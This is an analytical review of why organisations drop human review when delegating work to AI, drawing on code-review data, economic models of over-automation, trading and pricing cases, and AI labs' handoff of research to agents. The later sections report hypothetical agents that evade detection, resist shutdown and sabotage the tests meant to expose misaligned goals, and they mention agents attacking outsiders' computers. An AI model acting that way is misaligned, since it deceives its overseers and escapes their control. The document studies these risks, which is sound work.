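The surveys and experiments left out pressure to delegate, such as a boss asking for faster work or a colleague who was already delegating, so they provide no evidence of its effect. Use of Codex in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments jumped during a company-wide drive, but usage figures cannot show whether the staff would have chosen it anyway. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people what they want to hand over, both before and after their employer starts to expect delegation.

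## What does an organisation gain by taking the person out?

An organisation can have good reason to delegate even when it has no rivals. The Australian government had no competitors in collecting welfare debts, yet it still automated the job with Robodebt. Removing a person saves wages. It also saves time, because a process that needs someone's approval moves only as fast as that person reads, and only while they are at work.

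### Why the last human steps cost the most

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same arithmetic applies to an office in which people do some of the work at their old speed and machines do the rest faster:

speed-up = 1 / (human share + automated share / machine speed-up)

Each step's share is its fraction of the time the process took before automation. Suppose an application takes 100 minutes to process, and the office automates 90 of them with software that works ten times as fast. The software takes 9 minutes and the person still takes 10, so the process takes 19 minutes and runs about 5.3 times as fast as before. The person's step now takes up more than half of the total time, up from a tenth. If the office then hands half of that step to the software, the total falls to 14.5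 minutes, and the process runs about 6.9 times as fast as it did at the start.

Removing that last handover saves 4.5 minutes per application, as it would have when all the work was manual. If the office handles one application at a time through an eight-hour day, the saving would have raised its daily output from 4.8 applications to 5.0 back then, but now raises it from about 25 to 33. The manager therefore has a much stronger reason to remove the step.

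The formula also shows a limit on what faster software can achieve by itself. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the total time. Making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast would raise that to 1.25. The paper adds that the steps in real work rarely happen strictly one after another, so a faster tool may save no time if its output was already waiting for a scheduled review.

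The human step matters even more when people and software can work on different cases at once. An employee who spends ten minutes on each application can approve 48 in an eight-hour day, however fast the software is, and halving her time per case doubles the output. Waiting for a person adds further delay. Anthropic says that the vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight in auto mode, the setting in which a program checks Claude's actions, and finds their work ready in the morning. If an agent had to ask for permission at 2 a.m., a ten-second decision could delay it for seven hours.

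Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they go into the product. Anthropic sells the tool, and the developers who switched to auto mode may already have been more productive.

Organisations can also use faster machines to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, applies Amdahl's formula to work with AI agents, replacing the human share with the share of a task that is new and needs human thought. It notes that a firm could still greatly expand its routine work. But if the firm requires a person to approve each piece, the number of approvals grows too.

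### When a check pays for itself

Removing a check lets some errors through. A firm that counts only its own costs gains from reviewing a decision when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review and delay

A hypothetical firm uses an AI system to approve supplier invoices. The system gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the firm $1,000. A clerk paid $50 an hour spends six minutes reviewing each invoice, which costs $5. If she catches 90% of the mistakes, she saves the firm $9 per invoice, so the review is worth paying for. If she catches 14%, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers noticed planted dangerous commands, she saves $1.40, and the firm loses $3.60 on every invoice she reviews. The review breaks even if she catches half the mistakes.

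The time a firm allows for review partly determines how many errors its clerk catches, because people catch fewer when they hurry. Reviewing an invoice in 100 seconds costs about $1.39, so the review would just about cover its cost even if the clerk caught only 14% of errors. A firm may therefore keep a review that stops very few errors because it is so cheap.

| Situation | Error rate | Firm's loss per error | Errors caught | Saved per review | Does a $5 review pay? |
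|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 1% | $1,000 | 90% | $9.00 | Yes |
| Inattentive clerk | 1% | $1,000 | 14% | $1.40 | No |
| Better software, careful clerk | 0.1% | $1,000 | 90% | $0.90 | No |
| Rarer but graver errors, inattentive clerk | 0.1% | $100,000 | 14% | $14.00 | Yes |
| Supplier bears most of the loss, careful clerk | 1% | $100 | 90% | $0.90 | No |

Better software leaves a careful reviewer less to find, which weakens the case for having one. But if errors become rarer and much more serious, even an inattentive reviewer can be worth paying. A firm can't easily tell which situation it is in. If 1,000 invoices go through without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and if each mistake loses $100,000, the expected loss would be $300 per invoice. That average also understates the danger to a small firm, which a single $100,000 mistake could bankrupt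 before the savings from dropping the reviewer added up.

When others bear most of the loss, the firm drops a review that prevents more in losses than it costs. In the last row, each review costs $5 and prevents $9 of losses, but the firm would bear only 90 cents of that $9. It would have to bear at least 56% of the loss before it chose to pay this clerk. A health insurer that keeps the money after a wrong refusal has even less reason to pay for review, because a good reviewer costs it her salary plus the price of every treatment she restores.

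Liability can shift the loss back to the firm. Air Canada had to give a customer $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, although the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). But liability affects a firm's behaviour only if enough customers complain. If one misled customer in ten pursued a claim of that size, each error would cost the airline $88 on average. With a 1% error rate, a careful reviewer would then save the airline about 79 cents per conversation, far too little to pay for reading every conversation.

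The inequality leaves out the good decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the clerk rejected 1% of correct invoices and each rejection cost $200 in late fees and annoyed suppliers, her review would be worth about $2 less per invoice. The inequality also treats all cases alike, but a firm can choose which ones to check. Suppose software flags the 10% of invoices that contain 80% of the mistakes. Reviewing a flagged invoice saves $72, and reviewing any other saves about $2. The firm would check only the flagged invoices, which would cut its review bill by nine tenths and catch 72% of all mistakes. This depends on the software flagging the right invoices, since nobody would see the mistakes in the others.

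### More code, and not enough reviewers

Software firms provide the best evidence on these incentives because each stage of their work leaves a record. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared what each developer did after adopting AI tools with the work of a similar developer a year earlier, and estimated how much output rose for people using both autocomplete and agents:

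| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The researchers attribute the shrinking gain to the work people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is below 1, an unlimited supply of one brings only a limited gain if the other stays the same. For example, if 1% more code raised output at the next stage by 0.5%, their formula implies that unlimited code would raise it by about 26% with no change in people's effort there.

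The model assumes that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it. If software needed no review, the model would put no upper limit on the gain at that stage. A firm that drops review is therefore betting that the assumption is wrong, or at least that unreviewed work is good enough.

The pattern may have causes other than human bottlenecks. The largest drop, from lines of code to files changed, usually comes before a colleague sees the work, and may mean only that AI writes longer programs. Counting releases may also miss some gains, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. They cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people are slow to find them, but removing reviewers would solve neither problem.

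*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers fell behind at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product). The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and found that output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume grew 3.1 times, because more people were also contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

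| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

People did no less reviewing than before. Combining the shares with the growth in volume suggests that they commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests. But about nine times as many pull requests received no human review, and most of the reviewers' extra work was approving changes without comment. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing its human reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

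The company saw little sign that this was doing harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. In terms of the inequality, the loss from skipping review looked small. However, those measures can miss faults that surface months later and code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The target counted merged changes regardless of how thoroughly they were reviewed, so managers who watched only the target would not have noticed the shift.

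The doubling probably overstates AI's effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares them with other developers at the firm in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. The firm also offered unusually favourable conditions, with many new projects and no limit on spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

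Reviewers elsewhere are under similar strain. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Among people running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The same organisations may review their private code more closely.

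Automating checks does not necessarily reduce the work of the people who remain. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Contributors had responded to the tool by submitting more work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up. A firm in this position may conclude that partly automating review has failed and that it should remove people altogether, or it may slow the flow of new changes. The company He and colleagues studied had an output target, which made slowing down unattractive.

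Firms may also struggle to measure what they gain. METR (2026) had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. The results of its newer trial are unreliable, largely because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal probably makes the measured gain too small. A firm might therefore also find it hard to withdraw the tools, even if the gain turned out to be slight.

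### How strong are the reasons to keep people?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that changed its mind about replacing staff with AI. In 2024 it said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers would always be able to reach a person. But Ivanova reported that Klarna had two new freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

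Klarna's later figures look even less like a retreat. The company told investors that by the third quarter of 2025 its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. Customer service and operations still cost $50 million that quarter, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier, but active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

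Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna's customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions. Klarna says satisfaction did not fall. Both could be true, since a chatbot that handles thousands of simple questions well can keep average satisfaction up while failing the few people with difficult ones. Klarna guaranteed access to a person because customers objected, and that guarantee mostly matters for the difficult questions.

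Customers have more power where they can see the mistake and leave. McDonald's gave up on AI ordering at its drive-throughs after three years of errors, such as adding 260 Chicken McNuggets to one order, and the firm bore most of the loss itself. But a claimant who receives a wrong but plausible refusal from an insurer may not notice the mistake, and often cannot switch insurers.

Some firms misjudge how much work staff will still have to do after automation. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025, saying that a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that staff were working overtime. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted that it had assessed the jobs wrongly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. It is unclear whether the bank would have reconsidered if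 the union had not disputed its figures.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common among firms that cut jobs, but the figures are poor. The staffing firm Robert Half, which earns money when firms hire, surveyed nearly 2,000 US hiring managers. IBTimes UK puts the share who refilled a job they had cut because of AI at 32%, and TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* puts it at about 29%. The reports also disagree on whether this is a share of all managers or only of those who had cut jobs, which greatly affects any estimate of how often cuts fail. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that 32% of organisations that had dismissed staff because of AI later had to rehire, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*, which would mean that about two thirds did not.

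Large cuts were still the exception in customer service in late 2025. Among 321 service leaders surveyed by the advisory firm Gartner (2026), 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Gartner puts the share using layoffs at 31%, including those who planned them by early 2027. It also predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Some firms have made much larger cuts, including the software company Salesforce, which reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive.

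Checking costs seem to be a stronger restraint than liability in these cases. According to People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire*, 38% of the managers in Robert Half's survey who had brought jobs back said the work needed more supervision or quality checks than they had expected. The AI itself can also cost more than planned. TechSpot reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped spending per employee. But a firm can also reduce checking costs by checking less, so when bad work doesn't lose it money, these costs can lead it to remove people rather than bring them back.

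The most common reason in the same survey, given by 40%, was that AI lacked employees' knowledge of the organisation. Ford has hired, rehired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to fix quality problems that its automated systems had not solved. That number includes promotions, so it overstates how many people the company had wrongly let go. Still, Ford came first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality, and its chief executive says lower warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

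The risk of losing knowledge does little to stop an organisation from automating a task, because the savings arrive in the next budget and the loss may take years to appear. IBM says that its human resources assistant resolves 94% of routine queries, while the other 6% need a person. If those took five times as long as the rest, they would have made up about a quarter of the work before the assistant was introduced. IBM nevertheless plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, argues that a company that stops hiring beginners will have no experienced staff in three to five years. Beginners used to learn on the easy queries that the assistant now answers, so IBM will need another way to teach them to handle the difficult ones.

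## Does competition push firms to delegate more than they would choose?

Automating a clerk's work saves a firm money even if it has no rivals. Competition adds a further reason to automate, because a firm that keeps its clerks may have to charge more than one that doesn't. People who worry about this pressure often claim both that it makes firms delegate sooner and that it makes them delegate more than they would if they could all decide together. The first claim could be true without the second, because competition might only hurry firms towards a level of automation they all wanted.

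There is little direct evidence on how much competition speeds delegation. Li, Huang and Shi (2025) are sometimes cited as evidence, but they studied firms that invested in automation while under public scrutiny over labour issues, which is a different pressure. The argument that competition pushes firms to delegate more than they would choose is more developed, but it is theoretical.

### Why each firm automates more than all of them want

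*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of N identical firms that make the same product. People do all the tasks at first. A task costs w in wages or c with AI, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα, where k measures how quickly this cost rises.

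The workers are also customers. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore takes this much out of the industry's sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms charge the same price and share sales equally, so the firm that laid off the worker loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

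A firm acting alone goes on automating until the next task would save no more than it costs, which happens when s = ℓ/N + kα. Firms that decided together would count the whole loss, and would stop when s = ℓ + kα. Solving each equation for α gives the share of tasks they automate:

- each firm alone: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k
- all firms jointly: α = (s − ℓ)/k

The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the over-automation wedge. It is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms. The formula for a firm choosing independently does not include its rivals' choices, so its best choice is the same whatever they do. Even owners who foresee the outcome would not gain by automating less.

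In the paper's illustrative case, AI costs 30% of the wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product. If a task costs $100 in wages, automating it saves $70 and removes $35 from the industry's sales. With k set at $100, the paper's equations give these results:

| Firms in the industry | Tasks each firm automates | Extra profit per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income, compared with before |
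|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | 76% |
| 2 | 53% | $4.59 | 63% |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 | 55% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51% |

A monopolist automates 35% of the tasks simply because AI is cheaper. In an industry with very many firms, each automates 70%, twice the joint optimum. At that level, the cost of installing the AI and the fall in sales cancel out the savings, so the firms earn exactly what they would have earned if nobody had automated, while workers lose about half their income.

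Better AI makes this worse in the model. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates more than its rivals takes some of their customers, which gives every firm another reason to automate. When they all do, their market shares end up where they began. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

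An agreement among the firms would help only if nearly all of them joined and stuck to it. If five of the seven firms in the example made a pact, they would automate 45% of their tasks, the other two would still automate 65%, and each member would gain by leaving. A universal basic income would support people who lost their jobs, but it would not change what a firm saves by automating one more task. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task removes the wedge. In the example with very many firms, the tax would be $35, half of what a firm saves on the task.

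### How much depends on the assumptions

The gap between what firms choose alone and what would be best for them jointly depends heavily on λ, the share of their income that workers spend in the industry. A λ of one half is unrealistic for insurance. If an insurer's clerks spent 5% of their pay on the industry's policies, ℓ would be $3.50, and firms acting alone would choose 70% against a joint optimum of 66.5%, a difference they would hardly notice.

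Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model with several industries would show more over-automation, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is plausible, but it changes the cause. A monopoly insurer would bear almost none of the drop in spending caused by its layoffs, since its former clerks mostly bought food and housing from other firms. It would over-automate because it is small compared with the whole economy, and merging all the insurers would barely change that.

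The money firms save by automating also goes to someone. In February 2026 an essay from Citrini Research imagined AI layoffs leading to an economic crisis, and many economists rejected the scenario. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, argued that if competition wiped out a delivery app's margins, customers, drivers or restaurants would have the money instead. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, wrote that basic economic principles rule the scenario out. Both were answering the essay, not the layoff-trap model, which partly accounts for this objection. If owners spent half their profits in the industry, seven firms would act as if there were four, each automating 61% of its tasks instead of 65%.

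Barro's objection is stronger against the way the model counts losses. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and when spending falls, the price falls until customers buy all of it. People who still have their jobs therefore get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure everyone's gains and losses in money, and concede that this understates what consumers gain when AI raises output. The laid-off workers are still worse off, but it is harder to argue that everyone is worse off.

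The wedge also disappears if laid-off workers recover all their income. If they find better-paid jobs, it reverses and firms automate too little. Past layoffs have usually left workers with lasting losses. The paper presents the trap as a possible danger rather than a current one, because layoffs have not reached the necessary scale. It suggests looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs.

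Even if all this is right, the harm in the model is lost consumer spending. The share α measures how many tasks AI carries out, not who authorises them, so a firm could automate 70% of its tasks while people still made every important decision. The same algebra would apply to other harms that firms share. For example, if one firm's badly supervised agent made customers distrust every firm's agents, each firm would bear only part of the damage it caused, and would supervise its agents less than the firms would jointly prefer. Researchers would have to measure that damage before they could use the formula to judge whether it matters.

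### Selection for systems with more latitude

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes an argument about control in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the three conditions that biologists give for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. He argues that AI agents will vary because firms adapt them to different purposes, that new agents will resemble old ones because developers build on existing ones, and that the agents that work best will spread because firms buy and copy them.

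A practice can spread because firms copy it, even if no careful firm goes bankrupt. For example, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, a firm first checks everything its agent produces. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with a broad goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and gives the agent access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some firms tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught. Agents told not to get caught have more options, so they tend to earn more. Firms that refuse to adopt these practices lose business to firms that do.

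Agents that are hard to switch off would also last longer. If a firm has two agents doing the same job, and it can remove one in an afternoon but half its systems depend on the other, the second will probably still be there in ten years. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at people's expense. He does not assume that anyone designs agents to be hard to switch off, or that the agents want anything.

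He uses "selfish" very broadly, which makes the conclusion sound more alarming than some of the evidence for it. He writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. On these definitions, the spread of any useful but opaque software counts as selfish AI spreading, but it does not follow that deceptive agents will spread too.

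People also choose which agents to use, at least at first, so dog breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection in the wild. Breeders can choose obedient dogs, and firms can choose agents that stay within their instructions. Hendrycks makes the good counterargument that buyers reward whatever looks useful. The people who adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude still rated those conversations highly, and a firm choosing between agents could make the same mistake.

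The argument also holds only if firms that give agents more latitude still grow faster after failures are counted. Suppose that a tenth of an industry, by size, gives its agents wide latitude and grows 5% a year faster than the rest. If nothing else changes, those firms will make up half of the industry after about 45 years, or much sooner if others copy them. But if 5% of them also fail each year because an agent did something ruinous, the losses slightly outweigh the faster growth, and their share shrinks.

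Competition favours reckless firms only if their failures are rare or others bear the losses. A failure that ruins a firm once in a century would hardly hold them back, and they would look better managed for decades. Hendrycks thinks competition has already been eroding safety, and that successful systems have become steadily harder to inspect. One of his examples is the change from Deep Blue, the chess computer with explicit rules that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to programs that teach themselves to play. The newer programs are more opaque, but they are also much better at chess, so the example doesn't show that opacity helped them spread.

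### Do reckless firms lose?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect firms in most markets to bear the consequences of their own failures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define an AI arms race as competitors deploying ever more powerful AI with inadequate oversight, and they consider it an old problem with known remedies. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines went through periods when cutting corners on safety was profitable. Workers and customers could not easily judge how safe a firm was, so dangerous firms did not bear the consequences. These races stopped once regulators made firms bear them.

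Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla was also aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though they did not yet know how much this would hurt the company. They believe the link between safety and success in this industry is causal.

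Four companies are too few to prove that, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. But the explanation fits how the industry works. A crash is public and has an identifiable victim, and a regulator can take the cars off the road the next day. Few other uses of AI have all three. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a case that went differently.

Like Hendrycks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to remove the human in the loop. They think that a person who has to approve every action an AI system takes will turn into a rubber stamp, or the firm will be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". Unlike him, they think firms can keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shut-offs. They expect most jobs eventually to involve more of this kind of control work, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error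 prone to make business sense."

That last claim is true only of errors the firm pays for, and a health insurer rarely pays for wrongly refusing coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation should fill such gaps. They treat a firm so large that its failure would damage everyone as a separate problem of concentrated power.

They also think there will be time to respond, because AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. They had catalogued about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that firms must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators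 before a new ability has much economic effect.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Delegation has sped up among heavy users since 2024, and they now give Codex much larger tasks than they did in late 2025. But these users are mainly enthusiasts, and programmers can throw away bad code.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that caution can fail even in hospitals. The health software company Epic sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens after the doctor suspects an infection. Hospitals found out that the tool was poor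 only after they had started using it.

### Share trading

Financial markets come closest to the race that both sides describe. The same basket of US shares trades in Chicago and New York, and when its price moves in one city slightly before the other, a trader can profit from the difference. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that these opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each hardly changed. Trading firms had bought faster equipment, and then their rivals had bought it too.

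People take about a fifth of a second to react, so a firm that kept a person involved in each of these trades could not compete for them. The firms would probably all be better off with slower and cheaper equipment, but any one that slowed down would lose the business. Budish and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the clearest real case of firms delegating more than they would jointly choose. However, the firms handed over only a narrow decision. People still choose the strategies, set the limits on losses and can turn the programs off.

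On 6 May 2010, programs reacting to one another helped to cause a market crash. According to a joint report that year by the two US market regulators, a mutual fund company used software to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The software used trading volume as a measure of demand, so this activity made it sell faster.

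US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes, on top of an earlier drop, and recovered almost as quickly. The recovery began when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Regulators then introduced rules to halt trading in individual shares after sudden price moves, but trades continued without a person deciding each one. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of regulation working, and the rules did limit the damage from later shocks. But they came after the crash, and a similar chain reaction in a system that can't reverse its mistakes, such as a power grid, would leave less room to learn from it.

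### Petrol prices

Firms can profit at their customers' expense when they all delegate pricing to algorithms. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available. Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used decisions made at the brands' headquarters to isolate its effect.

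Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated the increase at 9% in markets with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted it. A 28% increase would raise a margin of 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents, adding €1.40 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

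Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the software may have softened competition. This can happen without a secret agreement, because a station wins no customers by cutting its price if the software at the station across the road matches the cut within minutes. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found something similar among five online retailers of allergy medicine. Some could change their prices several times a day and others only once a week. The slower retailers had little reason to cut prices, because a faster rival would immediately undercut them, and they charged more than the faster ones.

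These firms had no reason to regret delegating as much as they did. The evidence also doesn't suggest that rivals forced the first station in a market to adopt the software, since margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted it. That station may have wanted to stop setting prices by hand. The firms delegated more than was good for drivers, who had no part in the decision.

### Chess

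After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people played with computers. For some years the teams were stronger than either partner alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and when. As programs improved, the teams lost their advantage over computers playing alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person in such a team can now hardly do better than follow the machine.

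Chess tournaments ban computer help, and audiences prefer to watch people. If chess were an ordinary market, competition would have removed the human players. Each player would gain by using a computer, so the ban works only because organisers can search players and disqualify them. Firms in the layoff-trap model can't create a binding rule like this for themselves. The rule was easier to agree on in chess because people pay to see humans make the decisions. Someone making an insurance claim, by contrast, wants the right answer and would probably not mind if software provided it.

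### Which markets fit which account

| Market | Who pays when delegation goes wrong | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | The operator, as well as the victims | Narayanan and Kapoor: reckless firms lose |
| Customer service | The firm, if customers notice and can leave | Narayanan and Kapoor, for visible mistakes |
| High-speed trading | The trading firms jointly, and sometimes other investors | A race past what the firms would jointly choose |
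| Petrol pricing | Drivers | Neither: firms gain together |
| Health insurance and hiring | Patients and applicants | Costs fall on others, with or without rivals |
| Mass layoffs across many industries | Laid-off workers and firms that sell to them | The layoff trap, if workers don't recover their income |

Competition seems most likely to push firms to delegate more than they would choose where being slightly faster than a rival takes the whole profit, as in trading. In most businesses, a small lead in speed matters less. A bank that answers letters in two minutes gains little over one that takes an hour, and may lose customers if it makes more mistakes. McDonald's gave up its AI ordering even though its rivals were free to continue with theirs.

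Hendrycks's account fits best where a firm's customers can't see its mistakes, or where the firm doesn't bear the losses from them. Competition could make the problem worse in these cases, because a health insurer that reviews its refusals properly has higher costs than one that doesn't. But a monopoly insurer would have the same reason to refuse claims, so competition isn't the underlying cause. It might even help if patients could compare how often insurers wrongly refuse to cover treatment, and then switch.

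## How far have AI companies handed over their own research, and does their race speed it?

AI companies use their systems to build the next ones. They get the most capable agents first and compete over whose models improve fastest, so if rivalry pushes delegation too far anywhere, it should do so in their research. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of this research to AI agents "Handoff". They fear a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent whose goals differ from its developer's helps to train the next model, gives it the same goals, and sabotages the tests that would have exposed them. They present this as a risk rather than something that has happened, although agents from several companies have already attacked outsiders' computers.

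### Doing the research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November the share had passed 90%. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figures are hard to reconcile, because if people still wrote a fifth of eight times as much code, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. Claude probably wrote well over 80%, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated.

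OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Agents therefore ran for about 25 hours for every eight that people worked. The total includes agents that other agents started, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, and it doesn't measure how much research was done.

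In November a second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the figure at 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues describe this in their text as 5.7 agent-workdays per workday of human labour, but in a footnote as 5.7 per researcher per day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), it is per calendar day, including weekends. If so, and if researchers work five days in seven, the figure comparable with August's 3.1 is about 8, and running time grew about 2.6 times in two months rather than 1.8.

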